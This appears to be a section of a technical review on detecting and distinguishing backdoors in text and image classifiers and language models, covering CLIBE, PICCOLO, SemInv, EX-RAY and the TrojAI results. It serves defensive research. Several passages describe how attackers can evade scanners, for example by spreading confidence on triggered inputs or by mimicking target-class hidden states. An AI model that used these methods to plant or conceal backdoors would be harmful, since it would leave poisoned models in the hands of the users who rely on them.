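$$H=-\sum_i\frac{n_i}{N}\ln\frac{n_i}{N}.$$

$H$ is 0 if every margin falls into the same bin and $\ln 8\approx 2.08$ if the margins spread evenly over eight bins. She repeats the search for every pair of labels and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0, roughly the value for a standard normal distribution.

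Entropy depends on how tightly the margins cluster, not their size. The average margin would be a more obvious measure, but an attacker could lower it by training the model to be only slightly confident on triggered inputs. However, entropy would also be low if the weight change moved every sample by the same insufficient amount, so low entropy doesn't strictly prove that the samples flipped.

Zeng and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a very small network that sorts inputs into two classes centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. In their model, the trigger moves the average of one part of the input from $-\mu$ to $-\mu+\mu_t$. The proof finds weights $w'$ close to the backdoored weights $w$ such that

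$$w'^\top(-\mu)=w^\top(-\mu+\mu_t).$$

On average, the altered network then represents a clean input as the original network represented a triggered one. If the classes are far enough apart, no equally small change to a clean network has this effect. But the theorem models a dynamic trigger as the single average shift $\mu_t$, which assumes much of what must be shown to establish coverage. So evidence that CLIBE works on real styles has to come from experiments.

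### CLIBE's results

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 960 clean and 1,080 backdoored BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, covering four datasets. The triggers were a style (formal, song lyrics or poetry), the sentence template from *Hidden Killer*, and text with a certain perplexity. In the perplexity attack, a language model writes a continuation of each input, and the victim learns to recognise machine-written text of this kind. In the main tests, CLIBE's average F1 score was above 0.90 and its average area under the ROC curve was above 0.95.

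The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected, averaged over the eight combinations of dataset and architecture. DBS is the word-level search described earlier. FreeEagle, which the researchers adapted from image models, looks for a class whose scores inside the network differ abnormally from those of the other classes.

| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | FreeEagle |
|---|---|---|---|
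| Perplexity | 97% | 68% | 43% |
| Style | 95% | 25% | 47% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 20% | 52% |

CLIBE wrongly flagged about 3% of clean models. It used the same threshold throughout, while the researchers tuned the other methods' thresholds to maximise F1 on the test models, so the comparison favours the other methods.

CLIBE was weakest on syntactic backdoors, especially when the backdoor worked only on inputs from one class. In that setting it caught 96% of the style backdoors but 58% of the syntactic ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of explicit linguistic features in style and perplexity triggers. Attackers who spread out the model's confidence on triggered inputs to raise the entropy also had the most success with syntax, but CLIBE still caught over 70% of those models on average. It caught all 20 models backdoored by the attack that gives restyled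 text the hidden states of the target class, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

One case study comes close to the first test of coverage. Zeng and colleagues took a toxicity classifier with a style backdoor, found the weight change using only clean text, and plotted the final hidden states with t-SNE. Toxic reference samples landed near real triggered samples and formed a tight group, with an entropy of 1.11, compared with 2.89 in a clean model. The resemblance is suggestive, but t-SNE can distort distances. Both groups also had to reach the "non-toxic" side of the boundary, which would bring them somewhat closer together anyway.

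CLIBE finds a weight change, which gives no score for incoming text, so a defender can't use it to filter triggered inputs. CLIBE also doesn't remove the backdoor, although Zeng and colleagues suggest pruning the neurons whose weights changed most. A CLIBE scan can show that a model probably has a dynamic backdoor and which label the backdoor favours, but not whether the trigger is poetry or a subordinate clause.

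The researchers also used CLIBE to scan 49 popular classifiers from Hugging Face, and it flagged three. Two had entropies of about 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few errors on text with style, syntactic or perplexity triggers. With a 3% false-alarm rate, one would expect one or two such cases among 49 clean models. The third, a toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, had an entropy of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the test samples with perplexity triggers. Zeng and colleagues suspect a perplexity backdoor and reported the model to Hugging Face.

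None of these tests includes a trigger made only of word substitutions, such as Combination Lock, so there is less evidence on paraphrase triggers than on style and syntax triggers. The perplexity trigger is the most similar, since it also depends on the patterns of a particular text-generating program.

### Text generators and topics

To apply CLIBE to text generators, Zeng and colleagues attach a toxicity classifier to the suspect model and look for a weight change that makes the model's output toxic. They feed the classifier weighted averages of token embeddings, much as DBS does, so that gradients can pass through. The rest of the procedure is nearly the same, and the threshold is still 2.0.

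The CLIBE experiments on text generators covered 160 backdoored models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. CLIBE detected every backdoored Pythia and GPT-Neo model, 90% of the GPT-2 models and 80% of the OPT models. Its only false alarms were on 5% of the clean copies of one GPT-Neo model. But the triggers were fixed words and names, such as "Twitter" and "David Attenborough", and the defender already knew to look for toxic output. Because these triggers are static, the experiments do not show whether CLIBE can detect dynamic triggers in generators.

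Topics may be harder to cover than styles. Das and colleagues hypothesise that a backdoor triggered by meaning would be harder to remove than one triggered by specific tokens, because its signal spreads across the whole prompt and so has a more diffuse internal representation. They tested two defences, CROW and CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces suspicious tokens. The defences weakened both kinds of backdoor, but only with a substantial loss of general ability or a lot of extra computation. These results don't measure how diffuse the representations are. Planting a token trigger and a topic trigger in the same model and computing $R$ for each would test the hypothesis more directly. A low value for the topic would mean that no single recovered shift could represent it.

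## Telling a planted backdoor from a weakness that clean models share

A defender who finds a phrase or vector that produces a suspected behaviour still has to work out whether somebody planted the weakness, because clean models can have similar ones. For example, adding the refusal direction to the hidden states of an ordinary chat model makes it refuse harmless requests. A single change that pushes many different inputs to the same output is called a universal perturbation, and one that works on a clean model is called a natural backdoor.

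### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Wallace and colleagues (2019) searched for natural backdoors in text models, which they called universal adversarial triggers. These short token sequences make a model give a chosen answer when added to almost any input. One model they attacked was an ordinary classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The triggers cut its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. One trigger was the word "nobody", which occurred in the training data mostly in sentences that contradicted their partners.

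The search works the same way as trigger inversion, so it can also serve as a backdoor detector. Xie and colleagues used it to classify 80.2% of the TrojAI round 6 test models correctly, compared with 94.2% for SemInv.

Image classifiers have natural backdoors too. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a public model, trained on the ImageNet picture collection, that mistakes 78% of hummingbird pictures for juncos (another kind of bird) when a 25-by-25-pixel patch appears in the corner. An optimiser found the patch, which looks like a junco's eye and beak. They argue that such weaknesses are inevitable, because covering 80% of any picture with part of a junco picture would very likely make a model classify it as a junco.

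By one estimate, up to 40% of the 552 clean image classifiers in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. The figure depends on how large a trigger the defender looks for. ABS, a scanner that searches for small patches, flagged 218 of the clean models (39%) when patches could cover up to 900 pixels, and more than 400 when they could cover up to 3,200. A low limit could miss the larger planted patches, since they ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels in that round.

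### What the TrojAI organisers found

In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had judged to be backdoored, using each team's best entry. These made up 4–14% of the clean test models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and two of the 72 in round 2. Better entries may partly explain why these figures are below the 40% estimate, since the EX-RAY group had entered a scanner that filtered out natural triggers.

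Some of the agreement between teams could be coincidence. If four teams each wrongly flagged a random 10% of the clean models, at least two of them would agree on about 5% of those models. But the misjudged models also had features in common. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of them came from just one of the round's 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews. Either the grocery reviews produce natural backdoors, or models trained on them are unlike the models the teams used to develop their detectors.

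Misjudged clean models also tended to have more adversarial training, in which a model learns to give the right answer on deliberately altered inputs. This is surprising because the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and ABS did raise fewer false alarms in that round than in round 2. Both results could be right if moderate adversarial training helps but heavy adversarial training makes a model behave oddly enough to confuse detectors. The link between adversarial training and misjudgement did not hold in every round, and Reese and colleagues don't claim it is causal.

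They then attacked the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11 directly, optimising patches for both clean and backdoored models. In backdoored models, some of the small patches placed on the sign worked more than 80% of the time. When an attack started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of the patches sent pictures to the attacker's label, in effect recovering the backdoor. Excluding these recovered triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. The report concludes that natural weaknesses are real but milder than planted triggers, which worked almost every time, and that these weaknesses do not seem to have distorted the competition's scores.

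That experiment may understate the problem for scanners. It included five attempts per attack type on each model, each starting from a random class, whereas a scanner may check every pair of classes. Natural triggers are most likely between classes that look alike, such as two blue octagonal signs that differ only in a small central symbol. Five random attempts could easily miss such a pair.

A natural trigger can also be a feature of the scene with no fixed appearance, much like a dynamic trigger in text. A model that classifies aerial photographs may learn to associate football pitches with schools. It may then misclassify a military base with a pitch as a school, so an adversary who knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch there.

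There is much less evidence about natural backdoors in large language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of them. Their own experiments examine how models with planted triggers distribute attention, so those experiments don't measure how common natural backdoors are.

### Why a free vector is weaker evidence than a phrase

A search over text can use only sequences of real words, but Liu and colleagues observe in PICCOLO that an optimiser allowed a long sequence can easily flip a clean sentiment classifier's label for every sentence. A search over vectors has fewer restrictions, and in the last layer of a two-label classifier it is certain to succeed.

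Suppose the classifier chooses the target label when $w^\top h+b>0$, and let $s_i=w^\top h_i+b$ be the score of clean input $i$. The defender adds the vector

$$v=c\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad c>\max_i\frac{-s_i}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Each score becomes $s_i+c\lVert w\rVert>0$, so every input receives the target label. This holds for any nonzero $w$, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so finding a working vector in this layer is not evidence of one.

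When the shift is applied at a lower layer, the layers above may prevent any single shift from working on every input, so finding one that does is stronger evidence of a planted backdoor. But in BERT the optimiser still has 768 free numbers at each position, and defenders often have only 20 or so clean sentences per label, so it may find a shift that works on those sentences even in a clean model. The optimiser can also reach hidden states that no text produces, and LMSanitator's filter for out-of-range soft prompts removes only some of these.

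### Size and loss

Neural Cleanse and ABS both assume that a planted trigger is smaller than any natural change with the same effect. This assumption fails for the two octagonal signs because the symbol that distinguishes them is about as small as a planted patch. Both scanners reported the clean model as backdoored. In one test on TrojAI round 2, Neural Cleanse detected 180 of 252 backdoored models but also flagged 332 of the 552 clean ones.

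Attackers can also use large triggers. In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary things, such as two particular people in the same picture, and their appearance can vary between pictures. A search limited to small patches can't find this kind of trigger, and a search that allows large patches will find a patch that works as a trigger in nearly every model, including clean ones.

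Loss-based scanners assume that the search will reach a lower loss on a backdoored model than on a clean one. Xie and colleagues plotted the lowest losses that GBDA found, and the losses for clean and backdoored models overlapped, so no threshold could separate them. Some clean models had word sequences with a very low loss, while some weak backdoors kept the loss high. GBDA is a poor inversion method, and its failure to find real triggers probably explains part of the overlap. DBS also used a loss threshold, yet it classified more than 90% of TrojAI models correctly. A better search therefore reduces the overlap, but it can't remove low-loss solutions that clean models really have.

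### Sensitivity to a single word

PICCOLO's second test, word discriminativity analysis, measures how heavily the classifier depends on the presence of one particular word. Liu and colleagues first showed that a linear classifier could tell from BERT's final hidden state for the start token whether a sentence contained a given word. Across 500 random words, the average accuracy was above 90%.

For each suspicious word $w$, PICCOLO inserts the word into half of a set of sentences, trains such a linear classifier on the suspect model's hidden states, and keeps its weights $\theta_w$. It then measures how much each dimension of the hidden state matters to the suspected label. Starting from random hidden states, it moves dimension $i$ through its usual range and records the gap between the highest and lowest advantage of the target label over the original one. The average gap is $I_i$, and the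 word's score is

$$d_w=\theta_w^\top I.$$

A high score means that the classifier relies on the dimensions that record the word. PICCOLO classifies a model as backdoored if $d_w$ exceeds 170. In the earlier TrojAI example with a seven-word trigger, the word "belief" scored 193. In a clean model, the most suspicious word, "ignite", scored at most 119 for any label. Without this analysis, PICCOLO's accuracy on the round 6 test models fell from 0.907 to 0.769.

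The test assumes that no clean classifier depends on one word as heavily as a backdoored one does. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold empirically, and the test can wrongly flag a clean model that overfits to a common word in its training data. PICCOLO as a whole flagged 18 of the 240 clean models in the round 6 test set, or 7.5%. The formula also ignores the sign of each dimension's effect, so it relies on the earlier search to have chosen words that push towards the target label.

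Spreading a backdoor over several triggers did not defeat the test. When Liu and colleagues planted two to eight triggers in a model and tied each trigger to ten randomly chosen dimensions, PICCOLO still detected at least 88% of the models. A trigger based on style or topic is harder to detect, because there may be no single word whose presence the model records and uses.

### Position, label and length

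Many TrojAI backdoors respond only when the trigger is in a certain part of the text, or only on inputs with a particular label. SemInv's second test relies on this. Xie and colleagues insert the recovered trigger at the start, middle and end of each text, try it on texts with different labels, and shorten the trigger by 20%, 40% and 60%. They vary one condition at a time and record the largest difference in attack success rate.

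They kept a condition only if the difference it produced in backdoored models was at least 0.3 away from the difference in clean ones, a cutoff that they set by hand. To judge a new model, they convert the differences for its clean samples into distances from the median, scaled so that a value above 1.96 should be rare:

$$J^*=\frac{|J-\mathrm{median}|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

Here MAD is the median of the absolute distances from the median. If any value in the list exceeds 1.96, they treat the trigger as planted.

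Xie and colleagues state that this cutoff keeps false positives below 5% for normally distributed data. That is true for a single value, but the largest value in a list exceeds the cutoff more often. With 20 independent, normally distributed values, at least one would exceed it about 64% of the time. The method's high accuracy on TrojAI models suggests that the real values are not independent and normally distributed, so the accuracy figures are a better guide to its reliability than the 5% claim.

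The test also assumes that planted triggers depend on conditions differently from natural ones. An attacker can break this assumption by training a backdoor that works anywhere in the text and on every label. Natural triggers can also be conditional. The junco patch, for example, exploits a likeness between two kinds of bird and may not work on pictures of lorries. Shortening the SOS attack's trigger disables it, which should make the attack easy to recognise once the search has recovered all the trigger words. The need to recover them all may be why SemInv did worst on this attack.

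### Features that separate two classes

EX-RAY compares the features a trigger changes with those that normally separate the two classes. For example, a patch that turns hummingbirds into juncos by adding the features that distinguish juncos from hummingbirds is natural, while one that works through other features was probably planted.

To find the ordinary differences, EX-RAY takes pictures $x_V$ from the original class and $x_T$ from the target class, and searches for the smallest set of internal features whose exchange swaps both labels:

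$$F_{>\ell}\big((1-m)\odot h(x_V)+m\odot h(x_T)\big)=T,$$
$$F_{>\ell}\big(m\odot h(x_V)+(1-m)\odot h(x_T)\big)=V$$

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each feature in layer $\ell$, and $h(x)$ holds the features of picture $x$. The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a label by suppressing features of the original class as well as by adding features of the target class, and a one-way search can miss the suppressed features.

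The defender computes one mask $m_1$ between the two classes, and another mask $m_2$ between clean pictures of class $V$ and the same pictures with the recovered trigger. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_i\min(m_{1,i},\,m_{2,i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i m_{1,i},\ \sum_i m_{2,i}\Big)$$

With four features, the masks $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ share one of their two features, so the trigger would count as planted at a threshold $\beta$ of 0.8. Because the search can find different masks that have the same effect, EX-RAY also tries each mask in the other's place, and calls the trigger natural if the labels still swap more than 80% of the time.

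On models with patch triggers, this filter removed most of ABS's false alarms but also discarded some real backdoors, as the table shows.

| Models | Backdoored models caught, ABS → with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS → with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
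| ImageNet | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

The filter also makes it practical to search for large triggers. In a small test of 25 models, five of which had a backdoor, ABS flagged every model when its size limit was raised far enough to find composite triggers. With EX-RAY added, it still caught all five backdoored models and flagged only four of the 20 clean ones.

Liu and colleagues describe one false positive and one false negative from EX-RAY. In a clean model, two classes were so similar that an arbitrary smudge could change the model's prediction from one to the other. The smudge resembled neither class, so EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes of sign differed mainly in whether the border was red or white. EX-RAY therefore classified the planted trigger as natural.

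An attacker can create the second situation deliberately by training the model to give triggered pictures the same internal features as pictures of the target class. In a test on one such model and 20 clean ones, the scanner still detected the backdoored model, but its false-alarm rate rose from zero to 20%, while the backdoored model's accuracy fell by only one or two points. Stronger training of this kind raised the false-alarm rate to 65% and lowered accuracy by seven points. Text models are vulnerable to the same method. One attack gives restyled reviews the hidden states of ordinary positive reviews.

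### Comparison with a reference model

If the defender has a clean model trained for the same task, she can look for a trigger that works only on the suspect model. PICCOLO has an optional term for this in its search. In simplified form, with $t$ the trigger, $y^*$ the suspected label, $y_0$ the original one and $F_{\text{ref}}$ the clean model, it minimises

$$L\big(F_\theta(x\oplus t),\,y^*\big)+\lambda\,L\big(F_{\text{ref}}(x\oplus t),\,y_0\big).$$

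The second term penalises a phrase that also makes the clean model misclassify. It would steer the search away from a word like "nobody", whose effect comes from the training data and should appear in any model trained on it.

This comparison assumes that clean models share the same natural weaknesses. A weakness that arose by chance in one training run would be absent from the reference model and look planted. The opposite error occurs when an attacker chooses a trigger that already affects clean models, since the penalty would then push the search away from the real trigger. Liu and colleagues made the penalty optional because defenders may have no clean model to use. A reference model from an untrusted source could also contain the same backdoor.

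### Which tests work on hidden-state vectors

The experiments with these tests started from a trigger in the input, so how well the tests would work on a vector recovered inside the model is an open question. A defender could use the length of the vector in place of the size of a patch, but would have to divide it by something measured in the same model, such as the distance between the average hidden states of two classes. This is because doubling every final hidden state and halving $w$ leaves all of a classifier's answers unchanged but doubles the length of the smallest vector that flips them.

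Word discriminativity does not transfer directly to inverted vectors. It is informative because PICCOLO measures $\theta_w$ from the presence of a word, without using the suspected label. An inverted vector comes from a search for whatever pushes the output toward that label, so it will line up with the important dimensions in a clean model too. The defender could instead test for a style, without searching for words. She would rewrite ordinary sentences in, for example, Bible style, train a linear classifier to recognise the rewritten ones, and compare its weights with $I$, but she would have to guess the style.

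Only one of SemInv's three conditions, the label, transfers easily to a shift added at the last token. Such a shift has no position in the text and no words to remove, although one could test how quickly its effect disappears as it is scaled down.

EX-RAY's test transfers best, because it already compares internal features. The defender can add the recovered vector to clean hidden states, compute $m_2$ from the result, and compare it with the ordinary mask $m_1$. A text generator may not have two classes to compare. In a chat model, the nearest equivalent is to check whether a vector that makes the model answer harmful requests differs from the ordinary refusal direction. But Kim and colleagues found that planted backdoors overlap considerably with refusal directions, so a defender using this test could dismiss real backdoors as natural.

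A reference model helps only if its hidden states have the same coordinates as the suspect model's. This is roughly true when the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of the reference, but not when the two models were trained separately. LMSanitator's diversity filter and CLIBE's entropy test need no reference model because they measure how alike different inputs become under the recovered change. A strong natural trigger could also make inputs alike, which may explain some of both methods' false alarms.

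### When few models have a backdoor

As with LMSanitator's false alarms, small error rates matter a great deal when backdoors are rare. For illustration, suppose that a site scans 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and that its scanner matches LMSanitator's overall accuracy of 92.8% on both kinds. The expected number of flagged models is

$$0.928\times 10+0.072\times 990\approx 9.3+71.3\approx 81.$$

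Only about nine of the 81 flagged models, or 12%, have a backdoor. If half of the models were backdoored, as in most of the benchmarks, 93% of the flags would be correct.

A second test can improve this considerably if it makes different mistakes from the scanner. In TrojAI round 2, EX-RAY removed 91% of ABS's false alarms, but also 22% of its correct detections. At those rates, about six clean models and seven backdoored ones would remain of the 81 flagged models. The site could inspect 13 models by hand, but it would release two or three of the ten backdoored models. A second scanner that also looked for small triggers would help less, because both would tend to be wrong about the same models, such as the classifier with two similar signs.

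### Whether the question has an answer

Each of the tests above assumes something about what planted triggers look like. Khaddaj and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that some such assumption is unavoidable. They show that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data without information about the structure of the training data.

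Suppose an attacker adds 500 Bible-style film reviews labelled "positive" to a training set. Now suppose the same 500 reviews came instead from a religious website whose members like most films. The two training sets are identical, so the same training run produces identical models. No test of the data or the weights can show which model has a backdoor, because the only difference is how the reviews got there.

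Real attackers usually leave more evidence, because they want a trigger that works nearly every time and is rare in ordinary text. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, which gives them a detection method with theoretical guarantees. An attacker could violate that assumption by accepting a weaker trigger, but the attack would be less effective.

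A defender doesn't need to know whether a weakness was planted if she repairs whatever she finds, as BEEAR does. If the word "nobody" makes a classifier misjudge sentence pairs, the developer has good reason to fix the weakness even if it wasn't planted, and an outsider could still exploit it.

Repairing a natural weakness may reduce a model's accuracy more than removing a planted backdoor. In the EX-RAY experiments, Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored image classifiers to ignore the triggers that a scanner had found in them. The smallest working trigger grew on average from 19 to 97 pixels in the backdoored models and from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. Accuracy fell by 1.0 points in the backdoored models and 2.8 in the clean ones. These results would be expected if planted triggers have no legitimate use while natural ones rely on features that the model needs.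 Ten small models are too few to establish the difference, and Liu and colleagues describe the experiment as an initial look.

Repairing a natural weakness may leave a planted one in place. Reese and colleagues conclude that a defender can't be certain a model is clean after using any of the removal methods that the TrojAI programme explored.

Whether a backdoor was planted also matters for how to treat the person who supplied the model. Someone who planted one backdoor may have planted others, in the same model or in different ones, so a site that finds a planted backdoor has reason to remove all of that person's uploads. A natural backdoor is no reason to do so, and Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should blame a model's creators for it.
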